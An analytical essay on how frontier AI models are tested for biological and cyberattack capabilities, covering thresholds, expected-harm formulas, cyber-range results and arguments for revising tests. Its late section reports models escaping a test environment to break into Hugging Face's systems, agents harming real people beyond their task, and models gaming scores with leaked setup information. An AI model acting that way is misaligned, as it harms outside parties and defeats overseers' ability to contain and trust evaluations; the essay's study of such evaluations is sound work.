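The wording of CB-2 makes it easier to deny that a model has crossed the threshold than to show that it has. The threshold covers the whole process, from designing a weapon to using it, so one part that the model can't do is enough to deny a crossing. Showing a crossing requires evidence about every part, and that evidence will always be incomplete because nobody can ethically run the whole process. A company acting in good faith can therefore always call the evidence suggestive but insufficient.

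Suppose the process has eight parts, a model can replace the expert on all of them, and testers check each part separately. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly showing a weakness, at least one will do so 57% of the time. Testers who treat any weakness as decisive would therefore clear this dangerous model more often than not. With twenty parts, they would clear it 88% of the time.

Anthropic sets opposite defaults for its two thresholds. It says it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", but for CB-2 the default is that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. One of the limitations Anthropic counts against a crossing is that it couldn't check whether the model's biological designs would work. In 2025, by contrast, a gap in the evidence was a reason to add safeguards.

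If a weapon requires all eight parts, a model that can't do one of them can't replace the expert from end to end, and that conclusion isn't biased. It can be wrong, though, if the team could do the missing part itself or if better software would fix the weakness. Anthropic expects that better harnesses and prompts could probably reduce two of the faults testers found: inventing citations and losing track of requirements in long sessions. Wrongly concluding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold does less harm if the company adds safeguards anyway, but the threshold didn't require Anthropic to add them.

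### Warning levels between the thresholds

One proposed remedy is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on something a company can measure, such as how much time a model saves on one difficult part of the process, or how often an expert has to correct the model. The company would say in advance which result triggers which safeguard. Partial evidence would then favor adding safeguards, and a company that didn't want to add any would have to explain why.

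Mythos 5 is a useful test of this idea. Suppose Anthropic had promised in 2025 to restrict help with advanced biology if generalists with a model matched specialists in a planning exercise, or if a model cut the time for expert work to a tenth. Mythos 5 would have met both conditions. The pairs took two days, a twentieth of the graders' lowest estimate of 40 working days. Anthropic might have chosen the same restrictions, but outsiders could have predicted them, and a company in a hurry to launch would have found it harder to leave them out.

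But these warning levels would rest on the same kind of evidence as the thresholds. Nobody knows whether finishing a plan in a tenth of the time makes an attack more likely to succeed, so a tenth is as arbitrary as the limit of 2.8 in the Opus 4 planning trial. The figure of 40 days is also the graders' guess, and an exercise with six pairs could trigger a warning by chance. Search engines and ordinary laboratory software save time too, so a level low enough to give early warning would probably flag some harmless models. Warning levels would make companies' decisions more predictable, but they wouldn't make the tests more valid. They make most sense for safeguards that do little damage if the warning is false, and blocking a wide range of biology questions is not obviously one of those.

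### Who gains the most

Anterola and colleagues note that many tests of biological risk focus on beginners, which makes it hard to tell how fast models are approaching CB-2. Starting with beginners made sense because they vastly outnumber experts. But in Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5, the model gave more help to users with more expertise. There were also hints of this pattern in OpenAI's 2024 desk study.

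The same relative gain can matter far more for a trained person. Suppose a model doubles everyone's chance of success, from 1 in a million to 2 in a million for a beginner and from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 for a biologist. The biologist's chance rises by 1,000 times as much. Helping biologists would add more risk than helping beginners, unless at least 1,000 times as many beginners as biologists try.

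The people Anthropic says it blocked from possible weapons research were also trained scientists. These are only the cases Anthropic caught, so they can't show whether researchers gain more than beginners do.

The crop exercise suggests that the biggest gains may go to people with general training but not the relevant specialty. World-leading specialists already know much of what the model could tell them. Neither threshold closely fits a general biologist working alone, since CB-1 is about people with basic training and CB-2 is about well-resourced teams. The CB-1 safeguards also apply to biologists, so for known weapons the gap is mostly in the testing.

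### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' varied wording with a calculation. They start from the familiar product of attempts, chance of success and harm per success. They work it out for each route to an attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences:

$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left( N_{j,\text{AI}}\,P_{j,\text{AI}}\,h_{j,\text{AI}} - N_{j,0}\,P_{j,0}\,h_{j,0} \right)$$

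For route j, N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm if it does. The subscript 0 marks the values without AI. The total depends on how a company releases the model, so the formula multiplies the harm with AI by a factor that is 1 for public access, lower for vetted users only, and possibly higher for a model anyone can download and alter. A regulator could then decide how much extra harm is tolerable and hold every company to the same limit.

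The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step, because an attacker has to complete them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 3 attempts a year, that a success would kill a million people, and that an attack has four difficult steps. One expert thinks attackers would complete each step 3% of the time, and another thinks 30%. The regulator will accept 100 extra expected deaths a year.

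| | 3% per step | 30% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 123 |
| Expected deaths a year without AI | 2.4 | 24,300 |
| Largest acceptable increase in attackers' chances | 42-fold | 0.4% |

The experts disagree by a factor of 10 about each step, and so by a factor of 10,000 about the whole attack. If the first expert is right, a model could multiply attackers' chances by 42 before it needed safeguards, but if the second is right, almost any help would be too much. A tenfold mistake about the number of attempts or deaths would change the expected harm only tenfold. The example assumes that an expert who is too optimistic about one step is too optimistic about all. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel and the range would be roughly hundredfold, which is still far too wide for setting a threshold.

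The formula also shows that help can matter most on the steps attackers are least likely to complete. If they would plan well 80% of the time anyway, perfect advice on planning can raise their overall chance of success by only a quarter, while a step they manage 1% of the time leaves room for a hundredfold increase. Anterola and colleagues think the hardest steps are mostly physical or depend on hands-on skill, and these steps have the fewest agreed tests. They add that laboratory automation and AI systems that guide people as they work are making such steps easier. Attackers may also have several ways to complete a step. Three independent ways that each work 20% of the time give a 49% chance that at least one works, so counting only one of them understates the risk.

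Anterola and colleagues could start from records of real attacks for cybercrime, but they could not derive a figure for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no usable data on the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. Experts can estimate each of these, but there are too few attacks to check the estimates against. They also found no test that covers the whole process, is hard enough to distinguish between current models, and has been validated by the wider field.

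Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering the whole process, but their results vary from model to model. In a series that scored written protocols, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without a model. The ratio rose to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of a limit of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These differences could all be noise, because the samples were small and Anthropic published no margins of error.

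So Anterola and colleagues could only describe what a biological threshold for the lower, CB-1 level of help might look like. It would require safeguards if a model more than doubled the chance of success in at least a tenth of simulated scenarios, with the gain concentrated in the hardest steps. The expert estimates needed for those simulations don't exist yet. They also took the doubling from Anthropic's limit as an example, rather than deriving it from the harm calculation. In the hypothetical case above, a doubling would add about 2 expected deaths a year by one expert's estimate and 24,300 by the other's.

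### Forecasts of the crossing

Forecasters can skip the individual steps and estimate the overall risk directly. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, such as one that kills more than 100,000 people. Their estimate rose to 1.5% if AI systems match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters' estimates rose from 0.38% to 0.7%. The groups nearly agreed on the starting risk, but the biology experts thought such systems would multiply it by five and the superforecasters by less than two.

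Predicting when a model will cross the threshold is harder still. One forecast from the second half of 2025 expected AI systems to give experts substantial help with novel biological threats by late 2026. It relied on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and time horizons were doubling about every four months, so the forecast expected them to reach eight hours around April 2026. It expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by about December, which the forecaster assumed would be reliable enough to help experts with original research.

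The trend moved faster than that. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, though on a revised set of tasks. But long software tasks are another proxy, and nobody has shown that a model that can do them can also replace a specialist in biology. Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 suggests that the forecast came true a few months early if substantial help to experts is enough, but in September Anthropic still said that the model could not replace them.

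## Cyberattack tests, where the task can be simulated

Long software tasks closely resemble the work of breaking into a company's computers, though they are an uncertain proxy for expertise in biology. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so testers can build a copy of a company's network, let an AI system attack it, and check whether the attack worked. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this as one reason cyber threats have become real sooner than others. The other reason is that AI development favors skills that are easy to check, such as coding.

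A system that takes over a simulated network has already done much of what it would have to do to take over a real one. Passing this test is therefore less likely to be misleading than passing a virology exam, which a system can do and still be useless to someone in a laboratory. The main uncertainty is how much harder real networks are to attack.

### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

Testers call a simulated network of this kind a cyber range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a model gets credit for partial progress. A model can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments it reads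 and writes, per attempt.

AISI also sets shorter exercises that test one skill at a time. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The range is harder because the model has to complete a long sequence of steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

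It is tempting to conclude that the newer version was twice as good, but ten attempts can't show that. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a success rate is the Wilson formula:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives 36% plus or minus 25 points.

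| Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |

Each interval overlaps with the next. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine of their twenty attempts between them, chance alone would put the newer one at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the April interval would have been 22 to 40%. The average number of steps is more informative than the number of finishes because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

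For some purposes, though, ten attempts are enough. A single success shows that a model can finish the range under these conditions. The exact success rate also matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. At 11% per attempt, ten independent attempts have a 69% chance of at least one success, and at 60% success is almost certain.

### A trend that kept changing

AISI also estimates cyber time horizons, which, like METR's, measure tasks by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

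The revision was large. AISI put the 80% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. After a year, that would grow to 45 minutes if it doubled every 8 months, but to 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Measuring again after three months therefore corrected an underestimate that would matter to a government preparing for attacks.

The next two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both performed well above the November and February trend estimates. Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's tasks longer than eight hours in every attempt. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

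The February estimate had looked solid because leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. This agreement shows that the researchers had described past models well, but not that the next models would follow the same curve. AISI had warned that the curve was not a prediction.

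Whether a model will finish a long attack is especially hard to forecast because small improvements on each step multiply, as with the missing steps of a biological attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate on each from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the chance of finishing the attack from 30% to 60%. The steps in the real range aren't equally hard, so progress might instead stall at one step and then jump when a model gets past it.

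AISI was also running out of hard tasks. The longest takes 12 hours, and AISI had timed only a few people on the six longest. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because without the limit models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the results understate what an attacker who used more tokens could do.

### The range that was supposed to last

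AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for the attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives an interval of 76 to 100% for its success rate. AISI's chief executive said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

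The five hours in Engadget's headline was the time of the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. At that price, a hundred runs would cost about $17,000, far less than a laboratory trial with hundreds of people. Testers can therefore use a range to settle many questions about a model, as long as the model sometimes fails on that range.

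This result is more valid than the earlier ones because nobody planted a route for the models to find. When a designer hides a weakness in a network, a model that finds it is partly solving a puzzle that was meant to be solvable. In Zero Energy, the models found routes that AISI didn't know about. AISI also saw them run experiments and develop new techniques, which it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

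But a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off one standard protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software also lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and kept everything on the company's own machines, whereas most organizations now rely on cloud services.

The result was also an underestimate in other ways, because nobody guided the models and AISI thinks that better tools or larger budgets could have improved their results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That advice is right for this range but less clearly right for real companies, where the protections omitted from the test might have stopped the models. Peter Haigh of the UK's National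 Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organization. He also noted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities against two thresholds. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a "reasonably hardened" (decently protected) target. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

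In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out. The model had passed three kinds of test, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI already had safeguards to apply because it had been planning as though each new model could be High.

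One of the three tests was OpenAI's own set of simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would therefore pass a scenario 56% of the time. This lenient standard makes sense for ruling out a danger, but a pass is weak evidence that the model is reliable.

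A separate test was supposed to measure reliability. The new model scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, a difference of about three runs out of 102. OpenAI had judged the predecessor too inconsistent to rate High, so this small difference may have contributed to the change in rating.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of long attack scenarios, and the model solved none. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes OpenAI's High rating as a conservative approach to releasing the model. OpenAI had said only that the model might reach that level, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

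The next rating began the same way. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold. In biology, where OpenAI and Anthropic had also been unable to rule out dangerous abilities, neither had gone on to conclude from tests that a model had one. OpenAI still rated Astra's biological abilities High only as a precaution.

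OpenAI could test Astra further in cybersecurity because it could use real software in a laboratory. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that experts gave the model a goal and supervised it for safety, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also successfully attacked an operating system within 12 hours.

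These results are better evidence than Astra's perfect score on a public benchmark. OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated, because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it remembered. The company therefore made a second set of tasks from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

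Even so, the Critical rating required judgment. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert-led tests that OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but failed against fully hardened targets. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened". They also gave the model different tasks, and OpenAI let it use up to 64 helper agents at once.

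Astra's failures on Irregular's challenges are also inconclusive. It solved none of the seven in the most difficult category, but a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. The categories themselves are unreliable because they reflect predicted difficulty, and people are still poor at predicting which tasks will be difficult for a machine. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but only 30% of the "medium" ones.

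AISI's December result gives some independent support to OpenAI's rating, particularly the part about carrying out new attacks from a general goal. AISI gave the models only an objective, so they had to work out their own approach. The support is limited because the network was simulated and had no human defenders. Still, OpenAI's September decision looks better founded than its February one, and outside testers were able to check part of it within three months. OpenAI had meanwhile retired two of its three February tests because models scored too high on them.

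### Defenders and detection

The largest difference between these ranges and a well-run company is that no people defend the ranges. A real security team may notice an intruder and disconnect the affected computers. The Last Ones does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines but no security team.

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each of 32 steps. The attacker would get through all of them unnoticed 19% of the time, so a model that finished 60% of attempts on an undefended network would finish about 12% on this one. If the chance of detection were 10% per step, it would finish about 2%. A modest defense could therefore make a very capable model fail most of the time, and a test on an undefended network can't measure that effect.

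Judging by Irregular's short exercises, models seem to have improved least at avoiding detection. The table gives average success rates. The figures for GPT-5.3-Codex cover only some of the exercises, so the comparison with the later models is rough.

| Type of exercise | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 85% | 100% |
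| Avoiding detection | 53% | 51% | 52% |

AISI plans to add active defenses to its ranges. If the defenders are people, each run will cost more and the score will depend on their skill, much as the result of a Turing test depends on the interrogator. Automated defenders would be cheaper and more consistent, but a model might learn to beat those defenders specifically.

Results from undefended ranges still matter because attackers can choose weakly defended targets. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Unlike someone planning a biological attack, cyberattackers can also run the whole operation again the next day for $168, so expected harm could be high even if most attempts fail.

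### When the tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cyber test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. AISI later reported that AI agents in one of its own tests had taken actions against real people that the task did not call for.

These incidents are evidence that abilities measured on simulated networks can carry over to real ones. Hugging Face was a working company with its own security, and nobody had arranged its systems to suit a test. We can't estimate from these incidents how often such an attack would succeed, because failed attempts are less likely to attract attention.

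They also show that a score can be wrong even when the ability is real. According to CSIS, the OpenAI models obtained information that helped them cheat. Unlike a student who steals the answers to a chemistry exam, the models cheated by using the ability under test, which was breaking into computers. This showed that they had the ability, but their score could not be compared with that of a model that had done the assigned task.

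OpenAI had seen a milder version in February. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two simulated scenarios by using information that the test setup had exposed by mistake, which testers would have missed if they had looked only at the scores. When OpenAI fixed the setup and reran the scenarios, the model solved one in the intended way and failed the other.

Cyberattack tests can themselves be dangerous. This had seemed to be a problem mainly for biology, where a realistic trial would teach participants something harmful. In cybersecurity, the danger comes from the model, because testers need to switch off its safeguards to find out what it can do. They may therefore be running it in a more dangerous form than any customer can use. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July incident.

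To run a cyber test safely, testers need to know something about what a model tends to do, which a capability evaluation isn't designed to measure. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the July test to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In a later addition to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

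AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that it could resume most testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. AISI had originally given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. If a model now fails a test without that access, testers will have to work out whether it lacks the ability or would have passed with access.

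## The case for revising tests as systems get closer

AISI keeps replacing its cyber tests as models catch up with them, and ARC-AGI is on its third version. Designers know least about a danger when they write their first test for it, and they can learn a lot from systems that come close to the danger without reaching it. That is a good reason to revise a test, even though changing it after seeing the results can look like moving the goalposts.

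METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued for company policies with capability thresholds when hardly any existed. METR expected good test-based rules to take a lot of work and "iteration", and hoped companies would try out versions that regulators could later improve. METR credits much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

### From guesses to hard steps

The argument for revising tests goes like this:

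1. The first tests for a danger are guesses about what it will look like.
2. Systems that get closer to the danger show which steps are actually hard.
3. Designers can then aim new tests at those steps.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano praised Anthropic for naming concrete results that would trigger stricter safeguards, but called its tests "extremely rough and preliminary" and hoped for better ones with a clearer relationship to risk. Karnofsky calls abilities that should trigger safeguards "tripwires", and describes the first ones as educated guesses that companies and governments refine over time.

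Guesses about how hard each step is can be wrong in ways that nobody would notice without running an experiment. In the 2025 wet-lab trial, for instance, beginners found assembling DNA much harder than the researchers had assumed, and keeping cells alive much easier. Test designers who know this can replace some questions about keeping cells alive with questions about assembling DNA.

Later systems also let researchers measure how often a test gives a false pass, which they can't do in advance. Once several models have outscored virologists on a written test, researchers can check whether those models help beginners in a laboratory. If most of them don't, a pass by the next model is weak evidence that it will. The chess forecasters learned that their test had this problem from a single machine, after waiting 40 years for it.

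This approach assumes that nothing terrible happens while the designers are learning. Christiano told Patel in 2023 that GPT-4 posed little risk of catastrophe, so companies didn't yet need to be very careful with it. He thought they should above all check that this was true, notice when it stopped being true, and have a plan for that moment. A policy should therefore name the threats, the abilities that would make them real, the test results that would reveal those abilities, and the company's response. A company that couldn't carry out the response should pause until it could.

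One alternative to using early, flawed tests is to stop development until the tests are good. Christiano thought that an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world, but that companies could defensibly continue if they had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to growing risk. Another alternative is to finish the research before committing to any thresholds. Karnofsky replies that this could take years, and that companies would keep building more capable models in the meantime. Early, flawed tests are therefore easiest to defend if development will continue anyway.

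### Limit evaluations

Designers need a target when they revise a test. Karnofsky proposes describing a *limit evaluation* for each tripwire, the hardest test of the relevant ability that somebody could in principle run within a year or so, even if it would be difficult and costly. For a tripwire about helping people make known weapons, this would be an uplift study in which people without relevant expertise attempt harmless laboratory tasks as difficult as the hardest parts of making a weapon.

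For tests of how much AI helps trained people, Karnofsky points to the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. In a test for cyberattacks, professionals like those in a moderately funded state program would use the AI system against organizations that had agreed to take part. The test would show whether they could match what leading intelligence services have done.

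A limit evaluation is useful even before anyone runs it, because it shows evaluators what simpler tests should measure. If passing it requires a particular step, they can test that step alone, and a model that can't do it will fail the full evaluation. Suppose that guiding a beginner requires recognizing a failed experiment from a photograph. If a model recognizes only 5 failures in 100, evaluators can conclude that it is unlikely to pass without recruiting a hundred beginners.

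This works only if the step is necessary. The beginner might describe the photograph in words, or the model might suggest a check that doesn't need a photograph. Machines came to play chess like grandmasters without thinking like them, which people once thought they would have to do. Designers should therefore try each supposed prerequisite on systems that do well in the limit evaluation, and drop any that those systems fail.

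Karnofsky also suggests testing whether human experts can help less experienced people through instant messages, as a chatbot would. If beginners fail even with an expert's help, a more knowledgeable chatbot probably won't help them much either, and test designers should look at other kinds of help, such as guidance by video. If the beginners succeed, hands-on skill can't be the main barrier. Unlike a trial of a particular model, this study wouldn't go out of date when the next model came out, so it may be the best value of the experiments that nobody seems to have published.

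A model that passes a limit evaluation might be harmless in the real world. Karnofsky argues that developers should still assume a strong possibility of danger, because they would have no practical way left to check. A limit evaluation therefore has a clear consequence, which most tests lack. But this rule applies only to models that pass, and a model that gives real help can easily fail a trial with too few people.

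### Calibrating cheap tests against trials

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence about AI and biological risk, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | They don't convince sceptics |
| Tests of the model alone | Their link to real harm is unclear |
| Uplift studies in a real laboratory | They are slow and cost millions of dollars |
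| Attacks and near misses | They may come too late |

Stronger evidence isn't always more useful. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and much less to run again on each new model. Researchers might manage only one good uplift study a year. Even an attack might not settle the question. SecureBio expects the first successful attackers to be people who could almost have managed without AI, so investigators would struggle to show that the AI system had made the difference. SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in defending them, but it lists their flaws at length.

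SecureBio's most useful proposal is to use a few expensive trials to find out which cheap tests predict their results. It calls such tests "correlates of uplift", after the correlates of protection in vaccine research. A correlate of protection is an easily measured quantity, such as the antibody level in the blood, that predicts how well a vaccine will work. Once large trials have established the link, researchers can learn much about a new version of the vaccine from blood samples.

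Here is how this could work for AI, with invented numbers. Researchers run large trials in which beginners attempt a task with model A, model B or neither, and 10 in 100 succeed with neither. They also give both models a textbook quiz and a set of questions about the step where most beginners failed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra beginners who succeed, per 100 | 4 | 12 |
| Textbook quiz | 91% | 92% |
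| Questions about the hard step | 30% | 60% |

Model B helps three times as many people as model A, and although the two score almost the same on the quiz, their scores differ clearly on the questions about the hard step. When model C scores 75% on those questions, a straight line through the results for A and B predicts that it would help 16 extra beginners in 100. Its developer could have this estimate within days, before releasing the model.

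The estimate is fragile because a straight line fits any two points. Model C also scores higher than either model in the trials, and the relationship might change at that level. A trial with C would test the prediction. If C helped about 16 people, developers could trust the questions more, and if it helped only 5, they would need a different correlate. SecureBio warns that a test can stop working once decisions depend on it, since a developer could then lower a model's score without lowering its ability.

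The trials would have to be much larger than any so far. Distinguishing a 14% success rate with model A from a 22% rate with model B would require about 360 people per model, assuming the usual 80% power. In the 2025 trial, 77 people had access to AI systems and could switch between several models. Overall success rates are therefore unlikely to provide a good calibration soon.

The participants' chat logs are a cheaper source of test questions. Researchers could look for wrong answers that held participants up, put the same questions to a newer model, and add them to a benchmark. A reader of SecureBio's post suggested doing this with the 2025 trial, but warned that it would require many assumptions. The biggest is that a right answer would have led to success, since the beginner might still have failed at the next step.

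So far, developers have learned less about biological risk from better tests than advocates of this approach hoped. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and now works for Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had overestimated how much tests of capabilities would reveal. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic could not show that the risk was low and still had no compelling evidence that it was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect that models would cross a single line early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Cyber tests have improved faster because they are quick and cheap to repeat.

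### How early the alarm must sound

A better test is only useful if it catches an ability before the ability becomes dangerous. Suppose an ability doubles every d months and a developer tests for it every t months. In the worst case, the ability is just below the alarm level at one test and keeps growing until the next. To prevent it from reaching the dangerous level unnoticed, the developer has to set the alarm at this fraction of that level:

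$$2^{-t/d}$$

If the ability doubles every 4 months and the developer tests every 6, it can grow about 2.8 times between tests, so the alarm must be set at about 35% of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every 8 months, it can grow about 1.7 times, so the alarm can be set at about 59%. Any time needed to prepare safeguards after the alarm must be added to the 6 months between tests when calculating these thresholds.

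| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Test every 6 months | Test every 6 months, then 3 months to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 8 months | 77% | 59% | 46% |

An early alarm has drawbacks too. In the last column, the ability passes the alarm level nine months before it becomes dangerous, and if progress then stalls, it may never become dangerous. METR wanted tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms, and admitted that nobody could be sure of building them.

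A developer who gets the doubling time wrong can lose the whole safety margin. AISI, for example, shortened its estimate for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7. If a developer had relied on the first figure, tested every six months and set the alarm at 59% of the dangerous level, an ability just under the alarm at one test would, at the faster rate, have become dangerous about three and a half months later, two and a half months before the next test.

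Poor elicitation reduces the margin in the same way. If a test elicits only half of a model's ability, the warning has to come at half the calculated score. An Anthropic employee, commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, conceded that earlier tests had missed a significant part of the models' abilities, but argued that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation probably wouldn't have pushed them over. That was a reasonable defense at the time, but it weakens as models become more capable.

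Anthropic has changed its testing intervals as well as its tests. Its 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing used for training, adjusted for more efficient methods) and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold rule but extended the three-month interval to six months. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the company as saying that the shorter interval made teams test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. A critic there called the new rule weaker.

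Both had a point, and the formula gives a rough way to decide between them. With a doubling time of 4 months, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six lowers the safe alarm level from 59% to 35%. Even if the thorough tests revealed everything a model could do, the longer interval would be worth it only if the hurried tests missed more than about 40% of the model's ability. That is possible, since elicitation often makes a larger difference.

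The timing of assessments now depends less on the calendar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic supplements its regular Risk Reports with a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. In the summer of 2026, it made judgments about CB-2 much less than six months apart.

The larger problem is that the calculation needs a scale on which "twice as much" and "35% of the dangerous level" are meaningful. Time horizons provide a rough scale for cyber tests, but nobody has established how many hours would be dangerous.

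Biology has no comparable scale. A model that scores 44% on a virology exam isn't twice as able to help a beginner as one that scores 22%, and nobody knows what score would correspond to danger. The success rate of beginners in a laboratory would be a more meaningful measure, but it probably wouldn't double at regular intervals, because steady gains on the individual steps of a long task can produce a sudden jump in the chance of finishing it. A model might therefore reach a warning threshold set at a third of the dangerous level only shortly before it became dangerous. The formula is a reason to leave a wide margin in biology, but it can't be used to calculate the margin's size.

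### Abilities that arrive without warning

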